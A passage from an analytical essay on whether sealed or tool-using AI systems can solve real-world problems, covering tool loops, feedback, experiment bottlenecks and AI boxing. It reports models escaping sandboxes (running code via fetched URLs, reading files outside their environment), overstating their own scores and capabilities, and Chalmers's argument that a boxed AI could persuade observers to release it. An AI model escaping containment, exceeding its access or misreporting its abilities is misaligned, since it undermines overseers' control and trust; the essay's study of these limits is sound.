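Suppose the club member connects the language model to a program that searches the electricity company's notices, then asks the model whether its computer will stay on this Friday. The model writes a request in a fixed format, naming the tool and the street to look up. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the context window. The model continues from this longer text, and might request another notice or do a calculation. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of a request.

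*Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes the same loop in symbols. At step t, the context c_t holds all the earlier actions and observations. The model uses it to choose an action a_t, and the harness returns an observation o_t, so the next context is

c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_t).

The model can also write out a thought, which becomes part of the context but has no effect outside it. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so it retains information from its tools only while that information is in the context window or in notes the harness has stored.

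This way of alternating thoughts with actions comes from *ReAct* (2022), which gave language models a Wikipedia search tool for answering questions and checking claims. The method did better than acting without written reasoning, but only about as well as reasoning without the tool. Combining ReAct with tool-free reasoning worked best. *Toolformer* (2023) trained a model to decide when to call a calculator, a search engine or a few other tools. Example calls stayed in the training text only if their results made the following words easier to predict.

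*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the claim that ReAct works because alternating thoughts and actions improves a model's planning. It reports that on simulated household tasks the gains came mainly from worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, and that small changes such as synonyms could make the method perform worse. This is a good reason to doubt the claim about planning, but a search result can still contain a fact the model lacked.

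### Computation, information and action

A calculator or a code interpreter adds computation. It works on data the system already has, so by the data-processing inequality it can't add information about Friday's power cut. It can still help, as pencil and paper help with a sudoku. A code interpreter also helps with representation, because a model can use it to write the data structures the chess program lacked.

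Some tools, such as a search engine, a database or a thermometer, give the system information. Others give it influence by letting it act on something outside the model, for example by sending an email, paying a bill or running a laboratory machine. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorts tools in nearly the same way, into reasoning, perception and action tools.

In practice the categories overlap, because a system has to send a request to look something up online, and that request can do more than retrieve information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes an example from internal testing. The company found that if a tool could fetch any web address, a model could write addresses that made public web services run the model's code outside the sandbox. An operator who meant only to let information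 in could therefore have given the system a way to act. Anthropic then limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as search results.

### Four dials on a generator

Tools that act usually bring in information as well, because the harness reports what happened. Suppose the generator in the yard has four dials with ten positions each and starts at only one combination. If the only signal is whether the generator starts, finding the combination takes up to 10⁴, or 10,000, tries. Now put a lamp beside each dial that lights up when that dial is right. The model can set one dial at a time and needs at most 4 × 10, or 40, tries. At one try a minute, the search takes up to a week without the lamps and at most 40 minutes with them. (Turning all four dials on every try would reduce it to ten.)

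The model needs the same amount of information either way, log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. But a first try at the whole combination will almost certainly fail, so on average it yields only about 0.0015 bits. A first try at a single dial yields about 0.47 bits on average, roughly 300 times as much. A model that gets no signal can only guess, and each guess has one chance in 10,000 of being right.

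*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a test of long engineering projects, provides some of the best evidence on feedback. In two of its 26 tasks, agents had to write a program that turns drawings or 3D scans of machine parts into editable computer models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 16 such programs, all of which compared each model they built with the original drawing or scan and used the result to repair or choose between models. When the researchers disabled only that comparison, scores on unseen parts fell by 0.26 on a scale where 1 is the estimated ceiling. The programs ran without a network connection, so a sealed system could also use this feedback.

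Feedback is only as useful as the test that produces it. The agents could test their work on practice cases, but on average they scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases that counted. When the researchers asked the models to predict their hidden scores, the predictions were 21 points too high on average. In several of the worst results, the agent had never tested its work on anything like the hidden cases.

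In another task, the agent usually stopped soon after its feedback ran out. Agents had up to eight hours to design an electric aircraft and could make twelve test flights in a simulator. In all 144 runs that Cole and colleagues studied, Claude Opus 5.5 used all twelve flights. It typically submitted its design within about 20 minutes of the last flight, often with hours left. In one run, it explained that more changes "would be hard to validate".

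### What a bit of feedback is worth

A theorem from 2000 puts an upper limit on how much feedback can help. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure the disorder of a system by its entropy,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x. Entropy is zero if the state is certain, and it is 13.3 bits for a combination that could equally well be any of 10,000. A controller that acts without looking is called open-loop, and one that observes the system first is called closed-loop. The theorem states that

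ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

The left side is the reduction in disorder that a controller achieves with feedback. ΔH_open is the most it could achieve without feedback, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller's, here the information the controller has gathered. Each bit the controller gathers can therefore reduce disorder by at most one additional bit.

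*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a fuller treatment, defines ΔH_open as the most disorder a blind controller can remove from any starting point. With this definition, the reasoning is short. After an observation, the average uncertainty left about the system is H(X) − I(X; C). For any particular observation, the controller carries out a fixed action, just as a blind controller would, so it can remove at most ΔH_open more. The final disorder is therefore at least H(X) − I(X; C) − ΔH_open, and rearranging this gives the theorem.

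Touchette and Lloyd describe a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can leave the state alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, a controller that can't observe the state achieves nothing, because flipping an unknown state leaves it unknown. A controller that observes the state gains one bit of information and can use it to put the system in state 0 every time.

But if the controller also had a button that set the state to 0 whatever it was before, it wouldn't need to observe anything. Similarly, a sealed system could turn off every lamp in a building without knowing which ones were on, provided its output could reach the main breaker. So the theorem supports the sceptics' case less than it seems to, because missing information stops only those plans whose actions have to depend on that information.

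The generator belongs to the first sort. Turning a dial three positions doesn't help a model that doesn't know how far off the dial was, so ΔH_open is zero. To be certain of starting the generator, the model has to collect the full 13.3 bits from the lamps, failed attempts or a manual.

The requirement is harder to meet in a chaotic system, because new uncertainty keeps appearing. Touchette and Lloyd show that if every available action lets errors grow, the controller must gather at least as many bits at each step as the action with the slowest error growth adds. In the pinball example, errors grew at least fivefold with each bounce, so anyone steering the ball would need about 2.3 new bits (log₂ 5) per bounce. A sealed system would get none.

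*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes that the bound applies to a single action, and that physicists have found similar results for repeated actions. Low disorder isn't the same as success, since a generator that is certainly broken has very little disorder. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) mentions later work that extends the analysis to other control objectives. In every version the bound is a maximum, and a controller can gather plenty of information without using it well.

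### The same model with and without tools

The cleanest way to measure how much tools help is to give one model the same questions with and without them. Early tests of this kind found large relative gains from web search. In *ScholarSearch* (2025), a set of difficult academic questions, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini scored only 10.3 per cent with search, though that was more than four times its score without it. Even the larger GPT-4o scored 18.8 per cent with search. Web access didn't make up for the models' weakness at deciding what to look for or combining what they found.

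BrowseComp, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, measures how well a model finds facts that are hard to find online but easy to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 91.5 per cent for its new model. Some of that score may not come from browsing. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) took the search tools away from several agents and gave them four attempts at each question. MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, still answered 44.5 per cent of BrowseComp's questions correctly at least once. Across 24 pairings of a model with a test, the average was 38.9 per cent. The models may know a great deal, or the questions and answers may have been in their training text.

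*DeepStress* (2026) found that without search, small versions of GPT-5 scored 0 to 2 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus, a variant of BrowseComp, but 54 to 69 per cent on HotpotQA, an older test with questions drawn from Wikipedia. The value of search therefore depends on the combination of model and question, and a gain measured on one combination may not carry over to another.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that are hard even for specialists and that a quick search can't answer. Claude Mythos Preview gained about eight points on it from web search and code execution, according to an online summary titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Its successor, Mythos 5, gained 5.5 points, according to a forum post about that model's *System Card*. The other figures below are from Anthropic's report on the 5.1 models.

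| Model | Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Humanity's Last Exam | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | ArXivMath (research mathematics) | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Chartography (reading charts) | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Chartography (reading charts) | 29.6% | 83.0% |

The ArXivMath difference is five answers out of 196, so it could be luck, but the Chartography gains are far too large for that. In Chartography, models read values from unusual charts, such as wind roses and contour maps. The tools were an image cropper and a small isolated workspace with the image file and some standard software. They let the model enlarge part of the chart and measure it but brought in no outside facts, so the biggest improvement in the table came from tools that a boxed system could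 also use.

Giving a boxed system access to search ends its isolation but sometimes doesn't measurably improve its results. Cole and colleagues had five models attempt each of 26 engineering tasks eight times with a search tool and eight times without, and found no measurable average effect. Few of the runs with the tool used it, so the researchers told two of the models to research earlier work on five of the tasks before writing any code. Nearly all of these runs searched, but the researchers still found no measurable gain.

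The researchers also examined 363 runs that used the web. Material from the web changed the final product in 110 of them, and reviewers judged that it helped in 72 and hurt in none. But of the 180 ideas that agents took from the web and used, 132 also turned up when the same model worked offline. The web often helped by supplying a small missing detail. One agent had already planned a faster program for a graphics chip, looked up the exact syntax for an instruction, and had it working nine minutes later. The tasks were chosen to need a lot of engineering beyond anything already published, which probably made looking things up less useful.

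Search can also make answers worse. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) had four models estimate figures from datasets on subjects such as health and personality, with and without web search. Search raised the median error by 140 per cent for Claude Sonnet and 77 per cent for Gemini Pro. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four without search, seemed to improve, and that may have been chance. The experiment used only 25 questions from each dataset, but its results fit the idea that a poor web page can mislead a model with good internal knowledge.

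More searching doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test with Korean questions, raising the search limit from 10 to 20 lowered one model's accuracy by 1 point and raised another's by 4. Most models searched more on the questions they got wrong.

The cost of search can also be out of proportion to the gain. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) found that, on one set of tasks about shipping dangerous goods, search improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 5.6 points and multiplied its cost by 538. On multiple-choice questions, search made almost no difference for the three models tested.

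These tests mostly ask about things people had already written down, which suits a sealed model with a large memory. A model that scores 59 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam without tools still can't predict whether the power will go off on Friday, though a single search could provide the answer. The results support the narrower conclusion that a strong sealed model loses surprisingly little on problems when the information needed to solve them is already in its training text or input.

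### Settings that spoil a comparison

A model's scores with and without tools can differ for reasons other than the tools. When Mythos Preview had tools, it could also condense its context and continue for up to 3 million tokens, so part of its eight-point gain may have come from being able to work for longer. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic dropped the condensing and set the same limit of 1 million tokens with and without tools, which makes the comparison better. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores under different harnesses show how much such settings can matter.

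A web search might also find the answers to the test. Anthropic therefore blocks sites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam and has another model check the transcripts for cheating. In February, Anthropic (2026) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score with tools from 53.1 to 53.0 per cent after an improved check found three more cases. The correction is small, but nobody knows how many cases the improved check missed.

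Refusals cause a larger distortion. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes an outside test in which Fable 5 refused 9 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and scored 53 per cent. OpenAI's comparison table gives the same model 63.8 per cent with tools. The difference between these scores partly reflects the refusals, so it doesn't measure the effect of tools alone. The same table gives Astra 57.2 per cent with tools and no score without them, so we can't use it to work out how much tools helped Astra.

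### Can a model query its surroundings?

*Where AIs Fail* says that language models "can't query their environment" and don't understand even the small part of the network they run in, whereas animals are immersed in and aware of their surroundings. The post reports that Gemini didn't know which app it was running in and couldn't display the mathematics of a Taylor series on an iPad. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, couldn't run the blogger's tests because the editor didn't support an old testing format.

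These are real failures, but two of the three look like faults in the surrounding software. In the third, Gemini had no tool that reported which device it was on. An agent with a command line can get this information from the operating system. In most of the *OWE-Bench* tasks examined closely, Claude Opus 5.5 looked up its deadline in its first or second step and planned its work around it. Anthropic also reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 go beyond its intended access by exploiting a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside its environment, an incident the company rated as low severity.

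Models still make false claims about what they can do. OpenAI says that in one of its own evaluations, Astra was a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to misdescribe its capabilities and the means available to it.

The contrast with animals is also partly right. A dog in the club room would smell smoke without deciding to check for it, while a model with tools would detect the smoke only if it used a tool to check or if someone had connected an alarm to the harness.

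### Which systems are still boxed?

A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that it doesn't refute the claim about boxes. In the numbered argument, C is the set of problems within the box's context. Connecting the club's model to the electricity company's website replaces C with a larger set. When the model then finds the date of the power cut, it solves a problem that was outside the old set but is inside the new one. This is consistent with Premise 2, that a system can't solve problems outside the context it actually has.

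The sceptic's argument now covers fewer systems. It may hold for a model on an isolated machine without supporting any conclusion about the same model with a search engine and an email account. If sceptics broaden the word "box" to include connected systems, the context includes whatever the tools can reach, which makes premise 3 much harder to defend.

Many AI systems are already connected to outside tools. Developers have published tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) since November 2024, and Stein calls it the dominant open standard for agent tools. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that makes tools available to any compatible agent. Stein counted 177,436 of these tools in public collections by February 2026. Their most common purpose was reading data, but tools that take actions accounted for 65 per cent of downloads in February 2026, up from 27 per cent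 in November 2024. Tools for open-ended environments, such as a web browser or a whole computer, made up 14 per cent of the tools and 45 per cent of the downloads.

These figures count downloads rather than use, and may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. About 90 per cent of the downloads were for software work, and most of the tools that take actions do moderately important things, such as editing files. But some let agents make payments or trade on financial markets.

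Stein cites a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68 per cent of those with deployed agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person had to intervene. Similarly, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive files only if the user has enabled a tool that reaches them. An operator can change such settings in a minute, so a model may gain access to files without becoming any more capable.

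## Which problems need experiments in the physical world?

Access to files doesn't help when nobody has measured what a system needs to know. Suppose the club wants to know whether a new fuel will corrode the generator's tank within five years. The model can read everything chemists have written about similar fuels, but if none of it covers this one, someone has to put a piece of the metal in the fuel and wait. Sceptics such as the *Desystemize* essayist conclude that knowledge grows only as fast as experiments can be run, so thinking faster soon gains a system little.

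### A human with a laptop

The blogger behind Deep Dish used this argument in a 2025 essay on why they had stopped expecting AI to cause a catastrophe. They wrote that even an AI that thinks at an appreciable fraction of the speed of light has to test its theories against physical reality. That might give people enough time to start a dialogue with it.

Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* reproduces part of a podcast in which the blogger discussed the essay with two friends in machine learning, Vaden and Ben Chugg. Vaden argues that a person with a laptop already thinks at the speed of silicon, because they can run through ideas in simulation and pick a few promising ones to test. Nobody knows why we sleep, for example. An AI could produce theories very quickly, but to test them someone would still have to recruit participants, build apparatus and ship the parts across an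 ocean. Vaden thinks the big leap came with the computer, and that the step from a person with a supercomputer to a general AI is negligible.

Chugg agrees that experiments will always be the ultimate bottleneck, but he denies that the person and the AI are equivalent. A computer speeds up only the work that people hand over to it, and he thinks most creative thinking still happens in people's heads, at "the speed of meat". He asks Vaden to imagine a copy of Earth where everyone's brain is made of silicon and runs at light speed. He thinks that society and ours would surely soon diverge.

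The blogger sided with Chugg and came to doubt that testing is such a crippling bottleneck that it puts humans and AI on the same footing. An AI that had absorbed every book ever written could do a great deal of useful thinking before it needed another experiment. (The blogger still rejects the idea of a superintelligence whose knowledge people could never understand.)

### The speed-up calculation

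Vaden and Chugg are really disagreeing about how much of research is thinking. Let p be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and suppose thinking becomes s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and they use it to work out how much a program gains when they can speed up only part of it.

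A project might take 100 days, with 80 days of thinking and 20 days of experiments. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, it takes 0.8 days and the whole project takes 20.8, a speed-up of about 4.8. Making thinking another ten times faster saves less than one more day. The speed-up can never exceed 5, however fast the thinking, because the experiments still take 20 days.

If Vaden is right that computers already do most of the thinking that matters for speed, p is now small. If p is 5 per cent, thinking 100 times faster would speed up a project by only about 5 per cent. Chugg in effect claims that p is still large. Neither offers a measurement, and p must vary a lot between fields, from close to 1 for a mathematician to close to 0 for someone running a thirty-year study of ageing.

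The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* makes a similar but broader claim that AI's hardest problems limit how much it can transform the economy. In the example, experiments took a fifth of the original project's time but take 96 per cent of the faster one's, so almost any further improvement has to come from the experiments.

### What intelligence can't hurry

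Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks this still leaves room for very fast progress. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, where hiring more doesn't help if there are no spare planes, and wants people to ask how much extra intelligence helps when something else is in short supply.

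He lists five possible constraints. The outside world has its own speed, since cells and animals develop at a fixed rate. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can today. Human society imposes limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Finally, physical laws make some things impossible, such as travelling faster than light.

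Amodei expects intelligence to eventually overcome most of these limits, but not physical laws. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build the larger accelerator. The 20 days of experiments would then be fixed only at first.

His boldest claim is that more talent could increase tenfold or more the rate at which biologists discover broad tools such as gene editing and genome sequencing. He estimates that they make roughly one such discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. A small number of people make them, often repeatedly, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on lengthy searching. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Some of that delay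 may have been a wait for data, though, because biologists needed a good collection of sequenced genomes to learn that CRISPR stores pieces of viruses.

Amodei adds that many of these discoveries don't depend on each other. Independent projects can run at the same time, so making ten times as many discoveries a year doesn't require finishing any single project ten times sooner. Ten laboratories each running a 20.8-day project would produce ten results in 20.8 days. The number of laboratories then limits the rate of discovery, rather than the time each project takes.

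The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In slides based on their 2025 paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan follows a technology from invention through products and early adoption to the stage when people and institutions adapt to it. A language model is an invention, for example, and a code editor built around one is a product. Each stage has its own speed limit, so he expects the effects to take decades. The paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so it doesn't claim that the effects will be small. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the paper from Second Thoughts, explains that people might overestimate the pace partly because the tasks that are easiest to measure with a benchmark tend to be the least like complex professional work.

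These limits on adoption are good evidence about how fast hospitals or law firms will change, but weaker evidence about a catastrophe, which doesn't require millions of people to adopt anything. Someone planning harm also wouldn't wait for permission to run a clinical trial. Amodei makes a similar exception to his own list, saying that an AI with good aims wouldn't want to break laws or hurt people, and that one with bad aims is a different subject. Physical limits, such as the time cells take to grow, would still apply to someone planning harm.

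### Fewer experiments, or all of them at once

Clever design can greatly reduce the number of experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. Testing them one after another could take almost 20 years. If a chemist can mix compounds without spoiling them, she can find the active one in ten weeks by testing half of them together, keeping whichever half contains it, and repeating the process with that half.

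She can also find the active compound in one round, by testing ten mixtures at the same time. She numbers the compounds from 0 to 1,023 in binary, so each has a label of ten digits. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. She then writes 1 for each mixture that kills the bacteria and 0 for each that doesn't, and these digits, in order, are the active compound's label.

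Any design needs at least ten yes-or-no tests, because the answer contains ten bits of information, and at least a week, because the bacteria take that long to respond. Within those limits, the same question took anywhere from one week to 20 years, depending on how well the chemist thought about it.

The table applies such savings to the 100-day project, assuming that its 20 days of experiments are 20 one-day tests and that simulations take almost no time. Each row includes the savings from the rows above it.

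| Change | Thinking (days) | Experiments (days) | Speed-up | Limit with instant thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking becomes 100 times faster | 0.8 | 20 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Better design halves the tests | 0.8 | 10 | 9.3 | 10 |
| Simulation replaces half the rest | 0.8 | 5 | 17 | 20 |
| The last five tests run together | 0.8 | 1 | 56 | 100 |

The table leaves out the extra thinking that better design may take. But a system that avoids ten days of tests can think for up to ten more days without finishing later, and if it is 100 times faster than a person, it does as much thinking in that time as the person would do in 1,000 days. This supports the blogger's conclusion better than the comparison of raw speeds does, because careful planning can save time for a fast thinker when a slow one would finish sooner by just running the experiments.

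The last row assumes that no test depends on another's result. If each test depends on the result of the one before, the five still take five days and the speed-up stays at 17. A project therefore takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent experiments.

Researchers can automate some of this planning. In Bayesian experiment design, a program calculates how likely each result would be under each rival theory, then chooses the experiment that should best distinguish the theories. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) combines this method with a language model to discover mechanisms from little data. The research group Forethought examined a related worry, that AI developers would need years or decades to collect millions of examples of every job, and was sceptical that data bottlenecks would stop AI progress from accelerating.

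### Simulations without measurements

A simulation can replace an experiment only if someone has already measured what goes into it. Suppose the amount of a drug in the blood halves every h hours. The share left after a day is then

2^(−24/h).

If h is 12, a quarter of the drug is left. If h is 2, only about 0.02 per cent is left, roughly a thousand times less. The formula may be correct, but if nobody has measured h for this drug, evaluating the formula a billion times on a computer won't show which case is real. A few blood samples would settle the question.

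Biology has many such gaps. Amodei recalls that the large protein datasets he once collected were noisy and didn't record which types of cells the proteins came from, where in the cell they had been, or the stage of the cell cycle. A whole-cell simulation would need this kind of information. AlphaFold saves laboratories a great deal of work, but its developers trained it on protein shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

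If a treatment works for every plausible value of h, a system can choose it without the blood samples, just as it can turn off all the lamps at the main breaker without knowing which ones are on.

### Robin's drug candidates

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that uses this division between thinking and testing. Its language-model agents plan experiments and analyse the results, while people do the laboratory work. The researchers gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

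Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible mechanisms behind the disease. Its top-ranked mechanism involved cells behind the retina that swallow and clear away waste, and Robin suggested looking for drugs that make them swallow more. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 existing drugs, which a language model ranked by comparing them in pairs.

The researchers then tested the top five candidates. They grew the cells, gave them a drug for an hour, added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, and measured the glow three hours later. Robin had suggested using pieces of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used beads because they had them available. After they uploaded the results, Robin analysed them and proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of those. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

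According to Robin's analysis, ripasudil made the cells swallow 7.5 times as much as untreated cells, but a human scientist's analysis of the same experiment gave 1.75 times. Ghareeb and colleagues describe an extra step in the human analysis, a correction for background light, but it made very little difference, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap.

It is also unclear how many experiments Robin saved. Testing five drugs instead of 30 is a large saving if the ranking was good, but to measure how good it was, the researchers would have had to test a random selection as well. The idea wasn't entirely new either, since Robin's search had turned up one paper in which a related drug improved swallowing in human cells of this type. Each batch of cells also had to grow for another week after they covered the dish, so a faster model would have saved little time at that stage.

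*Nature* published the work in May 2026. The new version includes a validation in cells taken directly from human retinal tissue, according to its announcement, *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026). Any treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials (Nature Asia). Those could take years, because a dish of cells can't show whether a patient's sight has stopped getting worse.

### GPT-5 and the protein factory

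OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks automated much of the physical work too. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026), connected GPT-5 to a laboratory in Boston where robots mix and measure liquids. GPT-5's task was to find a cheaper recipe for making a fluorescent protein without living cells. The usual method is to take the contents of bacteria, add DNA that encodes the protein, and supply salts, sugars and other ingredients.

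In its first round, GPT-5 worked without any earlier results. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes and typically had to stand for 20 hours. The software then returned the yields, and GPT-5 wrote notes on them and designed the next round. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates with 29,527 recipes. The companies' headline figures of 580 plates and 36,000 recipes include further runs. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. One of these contained only glucose and ribose because of a unit conversion mistake.

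The cost fell 40 per cent, from the previous record of 698 dollars per gram to 422, and the yield per litre rose 27 per cent. People contributed a lot to these results. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty explains that humans chose the problem, the objective and the limits on the experiments (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*). Ginkgo's staff also wrote the robots' protocols, improved the stock solutions, and loaded and unloaded the machines. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round. By then GPT-5 had internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record, but the staff had also switched to better DNA and a better bacterial extract, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

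The published costs are 1,676 dollars per litre for the record recipe and about 1,283 for the new one. Of the 393 dollars saved, about 328 came from using less extract and DNA. But the robots put the same amounts of both into every mixture, so GPT-5 apparently didn't choose those amounts. At the old yield, this saving alone would have lowered the cost to about 562 dollars per gram. That reduction is roughly half of the total improvement. The other half came from cheaper ingredients and a higher yield, and the higher yield may be partly due to the staff's better materials as well as GPT-5's recipes.

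The trial is better evidence for running experiments in parallel than for needing fewer of them. Testing 29,527 recipes one at a time, at 20 hours each, would take 67 years. Six rounds of 20 hours add up to five days, so most of the six months evidently went on things like queues for the machines, new supplies and changes to the process. The last three rounds took only two months. More robots and better organisation could probably shorten such a project a great deal without making the reaction any faster.

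Shetty doesn't expect laboratory experiments to ever become unnecessary. Her company sells them, but nothing in the trial contradicts her. GPT-5 predicted several useful ingredients before it saw the paper about the record, but it couldn't tell from its notes which recipe would be best. For the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored the designs, and the best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs.

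### Choosing the next experiment

Newer models also have trouble deciding what to test. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a preprint from the company Gamow Labs, tested AI agents on 20 decisions from real records of drug discovery and genetics. Each agent received everything the laboratory knew at the time and proposed the next step, which was graded on 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent, though Astra typically took five minutes and Opus took 35.

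The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge, so they seem to have had trouble seeing which part of it mattered. This is a reason to be cautious about the second row of the speed-up table, where better design halves the number of tests. The scores may be a little low, because a laboratory's actual decision isn't always the best one and an agent could lose points for a good alternative. There were also only 20 tasks, and each agent tried each task once.

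Raw results can also cause trouble, as the two analyses of ripasudil suggest. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces a test of 100 routine tasks for this reason. Older tests rely on charts and images that scientists selected for publication, and these may hide how often real experiments fail or give conflicting results.

### 722 manuscripts

Mathematics doesn't require experiments in the physical world. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hadn't made public. They include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

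Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a formal language with a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Such proofs need no experiments, so p is 1 in the speed-up formula, and a system that thinks 100 times faster works 100 times faster. A sealed computer could write and check them. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what its title claims, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

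The other manuscripts have no formal proofs, and The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that they could contain errors. Human reading is then the bottleneck again. If a specialist needed a week for each manuscript, reading 722 of them would take one person about 14 years. The 722 results therefore aren't all established theorems yet, and outsiders can check the Lean proofs fastest.

Computation alone can verify a derivation from known physical laws, but a new law has to be tested by experiment, as Amodei's example of particle physicists illustrates. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* doesn't make this distinction when it groups physics with mathematics as a field where computation alone can verify ideas.

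### What it takes to check an answer

The subject of a problem is therefore a poorer guide to whether a boxed system can solve it than the kind of work needed to check a proposed answer.

| What checks the answer | Example | Can a sealed system do it? |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation | a proof in Lean | yes |
| Stored measurements | a computer model of a scanned machine part | yes, if the data are on the machine |
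| A fact that somebody knows | the date of the power cut | no, but one message could settle it |
| A short experiment that people can run in bulk | a recipe for making protein | no, it needs a laboratory for days or months |
| A long experiment | a drug to preserve sight | no, it needs patients for years |
| An event that happens only once | a plan to win over a particular official | no, someone has to try it |

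A problem can move up the table as measurements accumulate. Finding a protein's shape once required a long experiment, but now a calculation is often enough because AlphaFold's developers had enough measurements to train it.

A system may have the right answer even if it can't check it. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the system is 90 per cent sure of each, independently of the others. Untested, the plan has about a 35 per cent chance of working. At 99 per cent per step, the chance is about 90 per cent. Experiments are therefore most necessary where untested guesses are usually wrong, as in drug discovery, and where a failure would be damaging or would reveal the plan.

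This makes premise 3 of the sceptical argument stronger for some ways of having a large effect than for others. A plan that depends on a new weapon or an untried machine probably needs laboratory work, and the delay would give people time to notice. Raising money or finding an ally also requires tests, but they don't need a laboratory. To find out whether someone will lend the club 100 dollars, the model needs a way to ask and has to wait for a reply.

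## Can a boxed system affect the world through its output?

The model can ask for that loan only if its output reaches someone with 100 dollars to lend. If "context" means what a system can influence, the sceptics' claim is about outputs like this one, and Premise 2 is true by definition. The dispute is then over how much even a restricted output can achieve once people read and act on it.

### Chalmers's dilemma

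In 2010, David Chalmers asked whether people could run an advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing leaks out. He argued that a box with no output is useless. As soon as someone observes the system, information has come out and can affect what that person does. That matters because people can connect the system to the internet or give it a robot body, and a system that can talk to them could offer reasons to do so, such as the diseases it would cure.

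Keeping the system silent doesn't fully solve the problem. Chalmers argued that if it has read human texts, it could learn enough psychology to behave in ways that lead its observers to let it out. A leakproof box therefore also has to keep information from getting in. Its makers would have to withhold books, avoid conversation and remove any features of the simulated world that hint at who designed it.

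*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that a completely contained machine can't help with any real-world problem if it is denied all information about the real world. Even being asked to prove a particular theorem gives the machine some information about what people care about. A useful boxed system must therefore receive information as well as send it out, and a boxed language model already has a great deal of information about the world from its training text.

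Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave its box would almost certainly succeed, though he thought boxes were worthwhile for earlier and weaker systems. His dilemma shows only that a useful box has channels in both directions, not how much a system can do with them.

### What can one bit do?

One way to compare channels is to count the bits they carry. Suppose a boxed system writes a formal proof, and a simple proof checker, like Lean's, reads it. The operators see only a lamp, which lights if the checker accepts the proof. The lamp carries at most one bit per theorem. The system can leave the lamp off, but it can't light the lamp for a false theorem, because the checker would reject the proof.

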